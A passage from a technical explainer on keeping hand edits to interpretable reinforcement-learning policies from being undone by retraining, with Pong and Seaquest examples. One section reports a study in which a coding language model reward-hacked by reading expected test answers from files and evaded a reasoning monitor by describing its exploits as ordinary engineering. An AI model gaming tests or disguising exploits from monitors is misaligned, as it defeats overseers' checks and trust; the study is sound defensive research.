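
The concept reappeared mostly in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to related words. The model could therefore rebuild the concept from neurons that had not been removed. A soft tree that grows new tests during training could similarly rebuild a deleted rule if its inputs still contain the information the rule needs.

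The comparison with Pong is limited because Lo and colleagues retrained their models on a task that included recognising place names, so training directly rewarded the return of that concept. In ordinary Pong, a policy gains little or no reward from using the opponent's height again, unless its input about the ball is unreliable.

### When the reward opposes the edit

A misspecified reward does give training a reason to undo an edit. The difference is easy to calculate for a policy that follows an edited rule with probability $p$ and the old rule otherwise. Let $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a trainable number, and let $R_{\text{edit}}$ and $R_{\text{old}}$ be the average rewards for a game under each rule. If the policy chooses one of the rules at the start of each game, its expected reward $J$ has the gradient

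$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{edit}} - R_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose that the policy starts out following the edited rule in 98% of games, and that training takes steps of 0.1 times this gradient:

| Reward lost through the edit | Steps until the policy follows the edited rule in half of its games |
|---|---|
| 1 per game | About 570 |
| 0.01 per game | About 57,000 |
| 0 | Never |

In the last row, using the shortcut doesn't affect the reward. Real training uses noisy estimates of the gradient, so $p$ could still drift in either direction, and the shared weights, new copies and proxies described above could bring the shortcut back. But more training doesn't systematically favour the old rule, as it does when the reward is misspecified. In that case, a better learning algorithm would undo the edit sooner.

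Retraining might undo the line that Kohler and colleagues added to their Seaquest program. The line makes the submarine surface with divers, but the game rewards killing enemies. If the extra trips to the surface lower the score, retraining will tend to remove them. Restricting the policy's inputs wouldn't prevent this, because the policy can ignore the divers without relying on a misleading feature. Anyone retraining the policy would have to change the reward as well, or keep the added line fixed during training.

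Training can even remove a behaviour that would raise the reward in the long run. NetHack has a branch called Sokoban, in which the player pushes boulders into place. Solving it brings no immediate reward but gives access to equipment that is very useful later. The network in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments began with some ability to solve these levels but lost it during ordinary further training, as it shifted to strategies that brought rewards sooner. Discounting makes this kind of loss more likely. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.004% of its value.

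Comparing the ordinary scores of the edited and unedited policies before retraining would give early warning that the shortcut might return. If the edited policy scores clearly lower, training is likely to push it back toward the shortcut from the first step.

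## How can an edit be protected while the rest of the policy learns?

The most direct way to protect the Pong edit is a *mask*, a fixed restriction that stops the policy from using an input during and after training. If the learning program never receives the opponent's position, gradient descent can't put weight on it and CART can't choose it for a test. Delfosse and colleagues tried this with their SCoBots agents, whose design lets a person remove an object before learning starts.

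### Removing the opponent from SCoBots

A SCoBots agent lists the objects on the screen, uses fixed functions to compute relations between them, and passes the results to a small network trained with PPO. VIPER then distils the network into a tree. A person can remove object properties, whole functions, particular object pairs that a function is applied to, or actions. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents with three random seeds and 20 million frames per seed. They then tested the best saved version from each run in 20 games. The new agents learned to win with steep shots and scored 17.5 ± 1.8 on average, compared with 17.2 ± 1.9 for agents that received the opponent's position.

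Each network started from random weights rather than an edited policy, so the experiment does not show that a hand-written line survives retraining. It does show that an agent can learn Pong well with the mask in place, and the mask works the same way whatever policy training starts from.

### What the mask costs and what it has to cover

Removing the opponent cost nothing measurable in Pong, but removing inputs can be expensive elsewhere. These are the scores and training times for three games, with and without a person's guidance:

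| Game | Score without guidance | Score with guidance | Training time without | Training time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 7 h 41 min | 5 h 42 min |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 7 h 32 min | 7 h 26 min |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 25 h 12 min | 8 h 53 min |

In Boxing, guidance removed previous positions, speeds and velocities, so the agent could not tell how either boxer was moving. That probably explains much of the lower score, though the guided agents also differed in other ways. In Seaquest, the agents did better with fewer inputs and trained almost three times as fast.

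Masking the opponent's position in Pong also removes its legitimate uses. The policy can't aim at the part of the screen the opponent has left open, and it can't use the opponent's position as a substitute for the ball's when the ball flickers. The flicker may be tolerable, since networks learned comparable policies in every tested game except Kangaroo when Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added position errors of about three pixels.

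The mask also has to cover every proxy feature. Removing the opponent from the list of objects does this for all the relations, because the functions can't compute a distance, midpoint or velocity for an object that isn't on the list. Another of their experiments shows that removing only a relation, such as the distance between the paddles, would achieve little. When they removed all the relations and left only the raw properties, the neural agents got clearly worse in just one of nine games, and the trees in six.

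The same restriction should apply to the teacher. Otherwise, the teacher's actions may depend on the opponent's position, and the masked tree will be trained to approximate them from other inputs. PPO's value estimate could probably still use the opponent's position, since it is used only during training and doesn't choose actions, but nobody has tested this for an edited policy.

### Does the opponent have to go?

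Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, dispute that fixing the Pong shortcut requires a list of objects and properties. Their method, OCCAM, blanks out the background of the picture and keeps all the objects, including the opponent. They trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with several kinds of input and tested them on the modified versions:

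| Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale picture | 21 | −4.4 | not given |
| Objects in their original appearance, no background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| One picture layer per class of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents given a list of properties lost every point in LazyEnemy. Agents therefore relied most on the shortcut when they had the input that makes a policy easiest to read and edit. The proposed explanation is that a convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together, so it more easily learns to connect the ball with the agent's paddle, because the two touch when the agent returns the ball. A list gives values such as Ball.y and Enemy.y as separate numbers, without this spatial cue.

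This is a good reason to consider the form of the inputs before training, but it doesn't protect an edit. The opponent still appears in the image, so the policy could learn to use it with further training. The results also varied widely for some inputs. With white boxes, the interval for the LazyEnemy score ran from −2 to 20. A network that takes images as input also has no line for a person to edit.

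### Covering only some of the shortcuts

A policy may rely on several misleading cues, and a person might mask only the ones they know about. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes this case in a simple linear classifier. Each cue has a fixed influence, and the classifier adds the influences of cues that point to the right answer and subtracts those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is above zero. Training with a masked cue removes that cue from the sum.

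Suppose that the right feature has an influence of 3, cue A has 2 and cue B has 4:

| Masked | Only B misleads | Both cues mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, correct | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, wrong |
| A | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |
| B | 3 + 2 = 5, correct | 3 − 2 = 1, correct |

Masking A breaks a case that used to work, because A had been helping to outweigh B. Masking only B fixes every case. Alavi proves that masking more cues never makes the worst case worse, but it can make individual cases worse. The most efficient order is to mask the most influential cue first and continue until the right feature outweighs the rest. In simulations, the predicted direction of change was right in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons, and deep networks trained on images showed the same pattern.

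These were classification tasks, and the theory assumes that the cues are independent once the right answer is known. The opponent's current and previous heights violate that assumption badly because they are nearly identical. If a person masks one, retraining can move its weight to the other. Removing the whole object is therefore safer than ranking its features and removing them one at a time.

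### Penalising changes to a person's tree

A mask can't protect the general shape of a tree or a threshold that a person chose carefully. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a softer method called CoExplain, which turns a person's tree into a network, trains it, and aims to keep the result similar to the original tree.

The conversion gives each test two neurons, one for yes and one for no. For the test $x > \tau$, they compute

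$$a_{\text{yes}} = \sigma(x - \tau), \qquad a_{\text{no}} = \sigma(\tau - x).$$

The next layer combines the answers along each branch. Two answers with values $p$ and $q$ combine to $\max(0,\ p + q - 1)$, which is 1 only if both are 1. The output layer adds up the values of the branches that lead to the same prediction. The network also has spare neurons with zero weights, which training can use to build new rules. With strict yes-or-no tests, the network would match the tree exactly. The sigmoid $\sigma$ makes training possible but blurs the tests, as it does in a ProLoNet.

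A user can then choose between two kinds of training. The cautious kind changes only the thresholds, and the user can lock any threshold by freezing the two numbers that store it. If someone applied this to the edited Pong tree, the network couldn't replace Ball.y with Enemy.y, because the connections between inputs and tests would be fixed. The other kind can change every weight and therefore the structure of the tree. Its loss has three parts:

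$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}(\tilde y, \tilde y') + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topology}}(\hat d, d).$$

The first part compares the network's predictions $\hat y$ with the correct answers $y$. The second compares the predictions $\tilde y$ of a tree distilled from the network with the predictions $\tilde y'$ of the user's tree. The third concerns the *tree edit distance* $d$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one tree into the other. Users set $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with two sliders.

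A separate program computes the distance, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The network therefore learns to estimate it as $\hat d$. As printed, the third part is the squared difference between the estimate and the true distance, so it is zero whenever the estimate is accurate, even if the tree has changed completely. To pull the tree towards the user's version, training would also have to lower the estimate itself. Anyone reusing the method should check how the code does this.

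#### What the distance counts

Take a small version of the edited Pong tree:

```
Ball.x <= 0 ?
├─ yes: NOOP
└─ no:  Player.y - Ball.y > 0 ?
        ├─ yes: UP
        └─ no:  DOWN
```

If a node's label includes its feature and threshold, three possible results of retraining have these distances:

| Change | Operations | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The last threshold becomes 0.02 | One relabelling | 1 |
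| Enemy.y replaces Ball.y | One relabelling | 1 |
| A new test and a NOOP leaf appear above DOWN | Two insertions | 2 |

Measured by the distance, fully restoring the shortcut is no bigger a change than a trivial adjustment, and a smaller one than adding a new test that might be useful. CoExplain can give chosen rules a higher weight in the distance. With a weight of 10 on the edited test, restoring Enemy.y would add 10 to the distance, but so would changing the test's threshold by 0.02.

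For the Pong edit, even a small penalty could outweigh the benefit of switching to following the opponent, which gains almost no reward in ordinary play. The line that Kohler and colleagues added to their Seaquest program may need a larger penalty. If surfacing with divers lowers the score, the penalty has to exceed that loss, and nobody knows in advance how large it needs to be.

The penalty also applies to the distilled tree, but the network makes the predictions. In the earlier two-weight calculation, retraining could give the ball a weight of 1.5 and the opponent 0.5. A tree distilled from ordinary games might still contain only Ball.y and have a distance of zero from the person's version, even though the network would move the wrong way in LazyEnemy. Deploying the tree instead of the network avoids that problem, but the person has to check that CART hasn't picked Enemy.y as an equally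 good description of the network.

#### The study with 43 people

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five features. They trained the starting model on one part of each data set and gave participants a guideline rule from another part, so that participants would disagree with the model. Fifteen people could only read the model's tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it and ask for further training.

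| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance from the guideline rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Training recovered about half of the accuracy that hand editing had lost on the original data. The final trees were about twice as far from the guideline as the hand-edited ones, so the penalty preserved only some of the structure. Part of that distance was the users' own choice, since one participant said he had set the structure slider to its lowest value.

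Some participants noticed that training undid their choices. One objected that it had dropped the numbers of bathrooms and bedrooms, and another said it kept rejecting the age of the house. These complaints are closer to evidence of a reversed edit than anything in the reinforcement learning studies. CoExplain's main safeguard against such reversals is its interface, which shows the new tree beside the old one and lets the user accept only parts of it.

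All three tasks were supervised prediction, in which every example comes with a correct answer. Pong states don't come with correct actions, and changing the policy also changes which states it encounters. Nobody has yet tested a version for reinforcement learning. The first part of its loss would have to be a reinforcement learning objective, and the distilled tree would need states from the current policy's games.

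### Changing what earns reward

When the reward itself favours the old behaviour, a better approach is to change the reward, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Kangaroo. At each step, their extra reward pays the agent for moving in the direction that leads to the joey. On alternate floors this is left or right, and climbing earns a smaller amount:

$$r_{\text{extra}} = \pm\Delta x + \tfrac{1}{5}\,\Delta h.$$

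Here $\Delta x$ is the horizontal movement, whose sign depends on the floor, and $\Delta h$ is the upward movement. The guided agents scored 4,050 on average, compared with 2,777 without guidance.

This reward depends on movement, so the agent gets nothing for standing still, whereas the first bonus in Skiing depended on the skier's position. But the Kangaroo code works out the floor from fixed screen coordinates, so it could send the kangaroo the wrong way in a level with a different layout.

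An added reward can also discourage a shortcut. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its paddle near the ball's height. An untrained agent then made a winning shot about every 820 steps, down from 2,230. They also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent's position, even though it was still available, but they report no LazyEnemy scores for these agents. The result makes sense because the bonus is slightly larger for following the ball than for following the opponent whenever their heights differ, while in ordinary Pong a difference of a few pixels rarely affects the score.

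### Removing the shortcut's payoff

Instead of adding a reward, a person can change the game so that the shortcut stops working. In Pong, mixing LazyEnemy games into retraining would do this. The two-weight calculation gives a rough estimate of how many such games training would need. In an ordinary state with the ball and the opponent both at a relative height of 4, an update that strengthens the response raises both weights equally. In a LazyEnemy state with the ball at 4 and the opponent at −20, the same update raises the ball's weight by the same amount but lowers the opponent's weight by five times as much. If the errors are equally large, one LazyEnemy state cancels the effect of five ordinary ones on the opponent's weight, though real errors will differ.

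In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks during training. Their agent, a four-billion-parameter language model, earned reward when its code passed automatic tests. The reward was misspecified because the agent could also pass by cheating, for example by reading the expected answers from a file, without writing a correct program.

When an attempt passes the tests, the system checks what the code did while running. If it finds an exploit, it leaves that attempt's reward alone and asks a second language model to repair the task. The repair takes effect only if it meets three conditions:

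1. The description of the task and its scored tests stay intact.
2. The exploit no longer passes.
3. Known valid solutions still pass.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt against others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Suppose that 16 attempts include three exploits, one valid solution and 12 failures, and that passing earns 1. Before the repair, each exploit has an advantage of 1.73, so training makes it more likely. After the repair, the exploits earn 0 and their advantage is −0.26, while that of the valid solution rises to 3.87. If no attempt in the group is valid, though, all rewards are 0 after the repair and training has no better alternative to reinforce.

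Lu and colleagues trained on 256 tasks for 160 steps, then tested the models on 120 new tasks that still had their flaws:

| Training | Exploits during training | Exploits in new tasks | New tasks solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a model that reads the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on how the code runs | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
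| Removing tasks with detected exploits | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repairing tasks | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Repairing tasks, starting from a model that already cheats | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

The last row matters most for retraining. Removing the reward for exploits in the training tasks cut their rate there from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still cheated in most of the new tasks. An edited tree may be in a better position than that model because a person has already removed the unwanted behavior. A network copied from an unedited teacher would start with that behavior.

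The penalty based on the agent's reasoning failed because the agent learned to describe its exploits as ordinary engineering, such as preparing a cache. A penalty on a distilled tree could fail in a similar way if training finds a network that acts differently from its tree while the tree looks right.

The conditions for accepting a repair would also help in choosing Pong variations. The shortcut should fail in the variation, but an agent should still be able to play by following the ball. The PPO scores from *HackAtari* show that LazyEnemy meets both conditions.

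### Freezing part of the policy

To keep a line exactly as written, a person can exclude it from learning. Work on hierarchical reinforcement learning has studied such policies for decades. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a method from Ron Parr's 1998 dissertation in which a programmer writes a controller and marks the points where the right action is unknown. The agent learns only what to do at those points. ALisp, the subject of *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012), offers the same idea as a programming language. A partly frozen Pong policy could look like this:

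```
if Ball.x <= 0:
    choose from UP, NOOP, DOWN      (learned)
elif Player.y - Ball.y > 0.1:
    UP                              (frozen)
elif Player.y - Ball.y < -0.1:
    DOWN                            (frozen)
else:
    NOOP                            (frozen)
```

To the learner, the frozen lines are part of the environment. By a basic theorem, every way of filling in the open choices corresponds to a policy in an equivalent decision problem, so a suitable algorithm can find the best policy that the fixed code allows. It can't find a better policy that breaks the programmer's rules, so a frozen threshold of 0.1 stays in place even if it is a poor choice.

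A sketch in a program search gives similar protection, but freezing a soft tree takes more care. A person must freeze the edited test's weights (including the zero for Enemy.y), its threshold, its steepness and every test above it. Otherwise, training can send the relevant states down another branch. The leaves below the edited test need freezing too. Even then, if a soft test chooses the intended branch with a probability of 88%, other leaves determine the remaining 12% of the decision, and they may still be learning. The training code must also exempt the frozen numbers from weight decay.

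Chen and colleagues warn that freezing whole rules may be "overly restrictive" and lower accuracy, so they prefer weighted penalties. The experiments with REVEL showed a similar drawback.

The learned parts may also learn to avoid situations where the frozen ones apply. For example, a Seaquest policy might have a frozen rule to surface whenever there is a diver on board. If surfacing lowers the score, the rest of the policy can learn not to pick up divers, and the rule will stay in the code without ever applying. This is a conjecture, but it follows from the way the learner treats frozen code. The person editing the policy would need to record how often the rule applies as well as whether it is still there.

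### Testing after every round

Even with these protections, the policy still needs tests. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 study of image classifiers, extracts logical rules from a trained network to find a misleading feature, retrains the network to reduce that feature's effect, and then extracts rules again to see whether the feature is gone. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background tends to match the species, this removed the shortcut. A person could similarly distil a policy again after each round of retraining to check whether the edit has survived.

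The new tree may miss a dependence that only matters in unusual states, so the person should also change the opponent's position in recorded states. The comparison described earlier counts how often the action changes, but Alavi's theory shows how that count can mislead. Suppose the right feature has an influence of 3 and two opponent-related inputs have 2 each. Reversing either opponent-related input leaves a total of 3, so the action stays the same. Reversing both gives −1, and the policy fails. This is another reason to change all the opponent-related inputs together. The test should also measure changes in the action's probability, which can reveal a growing dependence before any action changes.

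A reasonable routine for Pong would be:

1. Save the edited policy and a set of states from ordinary Pong and LazyEnemy.
2. After each round of training, move the opponent in those states and compare the resulting changes in probability with those from an irrelevant input, such as the displayed score.
3. Play full games of LazyEnemy.
4. If the policy fails, return to the last version that passed.

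The games take little compute to run. Blüml and colleagues, in their study of simplified Atari games, note that the modified versions run about as fast as the originals. But someone who keeps choosing the policy with the best LazyEnemy score is in effect training on that score, so at least one variation should be kept for a final test.

### Choosing between the protections

No study has compared these methods on the same edited policy. The table combines the evidence above with what follows from each method's design.

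| Protection | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | The policy can't use the removed inputs | All legitimate uses of those inputs | A proxy feature remains, or the reward opposes the edit for another reason |
| Distance penalty | Nothing definite; large changes become less likely | Repeated distillation and a well-chosen penalty | A small change restores the shortcut, or the network changes while its tree doesn't |
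| Added reward | Nothing definite; training favours the intended behaviour | Someone has to design and test the reward | The agent collects the bonus in an unintended way |
| Changed environment | The known shortcut no longer pays in the changed games | Suitable variations and extra training | The habit survives in games that nobody changed |
| Frozen nodes | The frozen lines stay as written | Those lines can't improve | The learned parts override or avoid them |
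| Repeated testing | Nothing about future training | Extra games after every round | The fault appears only in untested situations |

For the Pong edit, masking the whole opponent is the natural first choice because agents have already learned to play well with this mask, and its protection doesn't weaken as training continues. A full mask won't work if the policy needs to aim away from the opponent. An untested alternative is to freeze the lines that move the paddle to the ball, let only the choice of shot depend on the opponent, and use LazyEnemy games in both training and testing.

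A mask can't protect the Seaquest edit, but rewarding each rescued diver would address the cause of that fault. Freezing the added line until the new reward takes effect could keep training from removing it.
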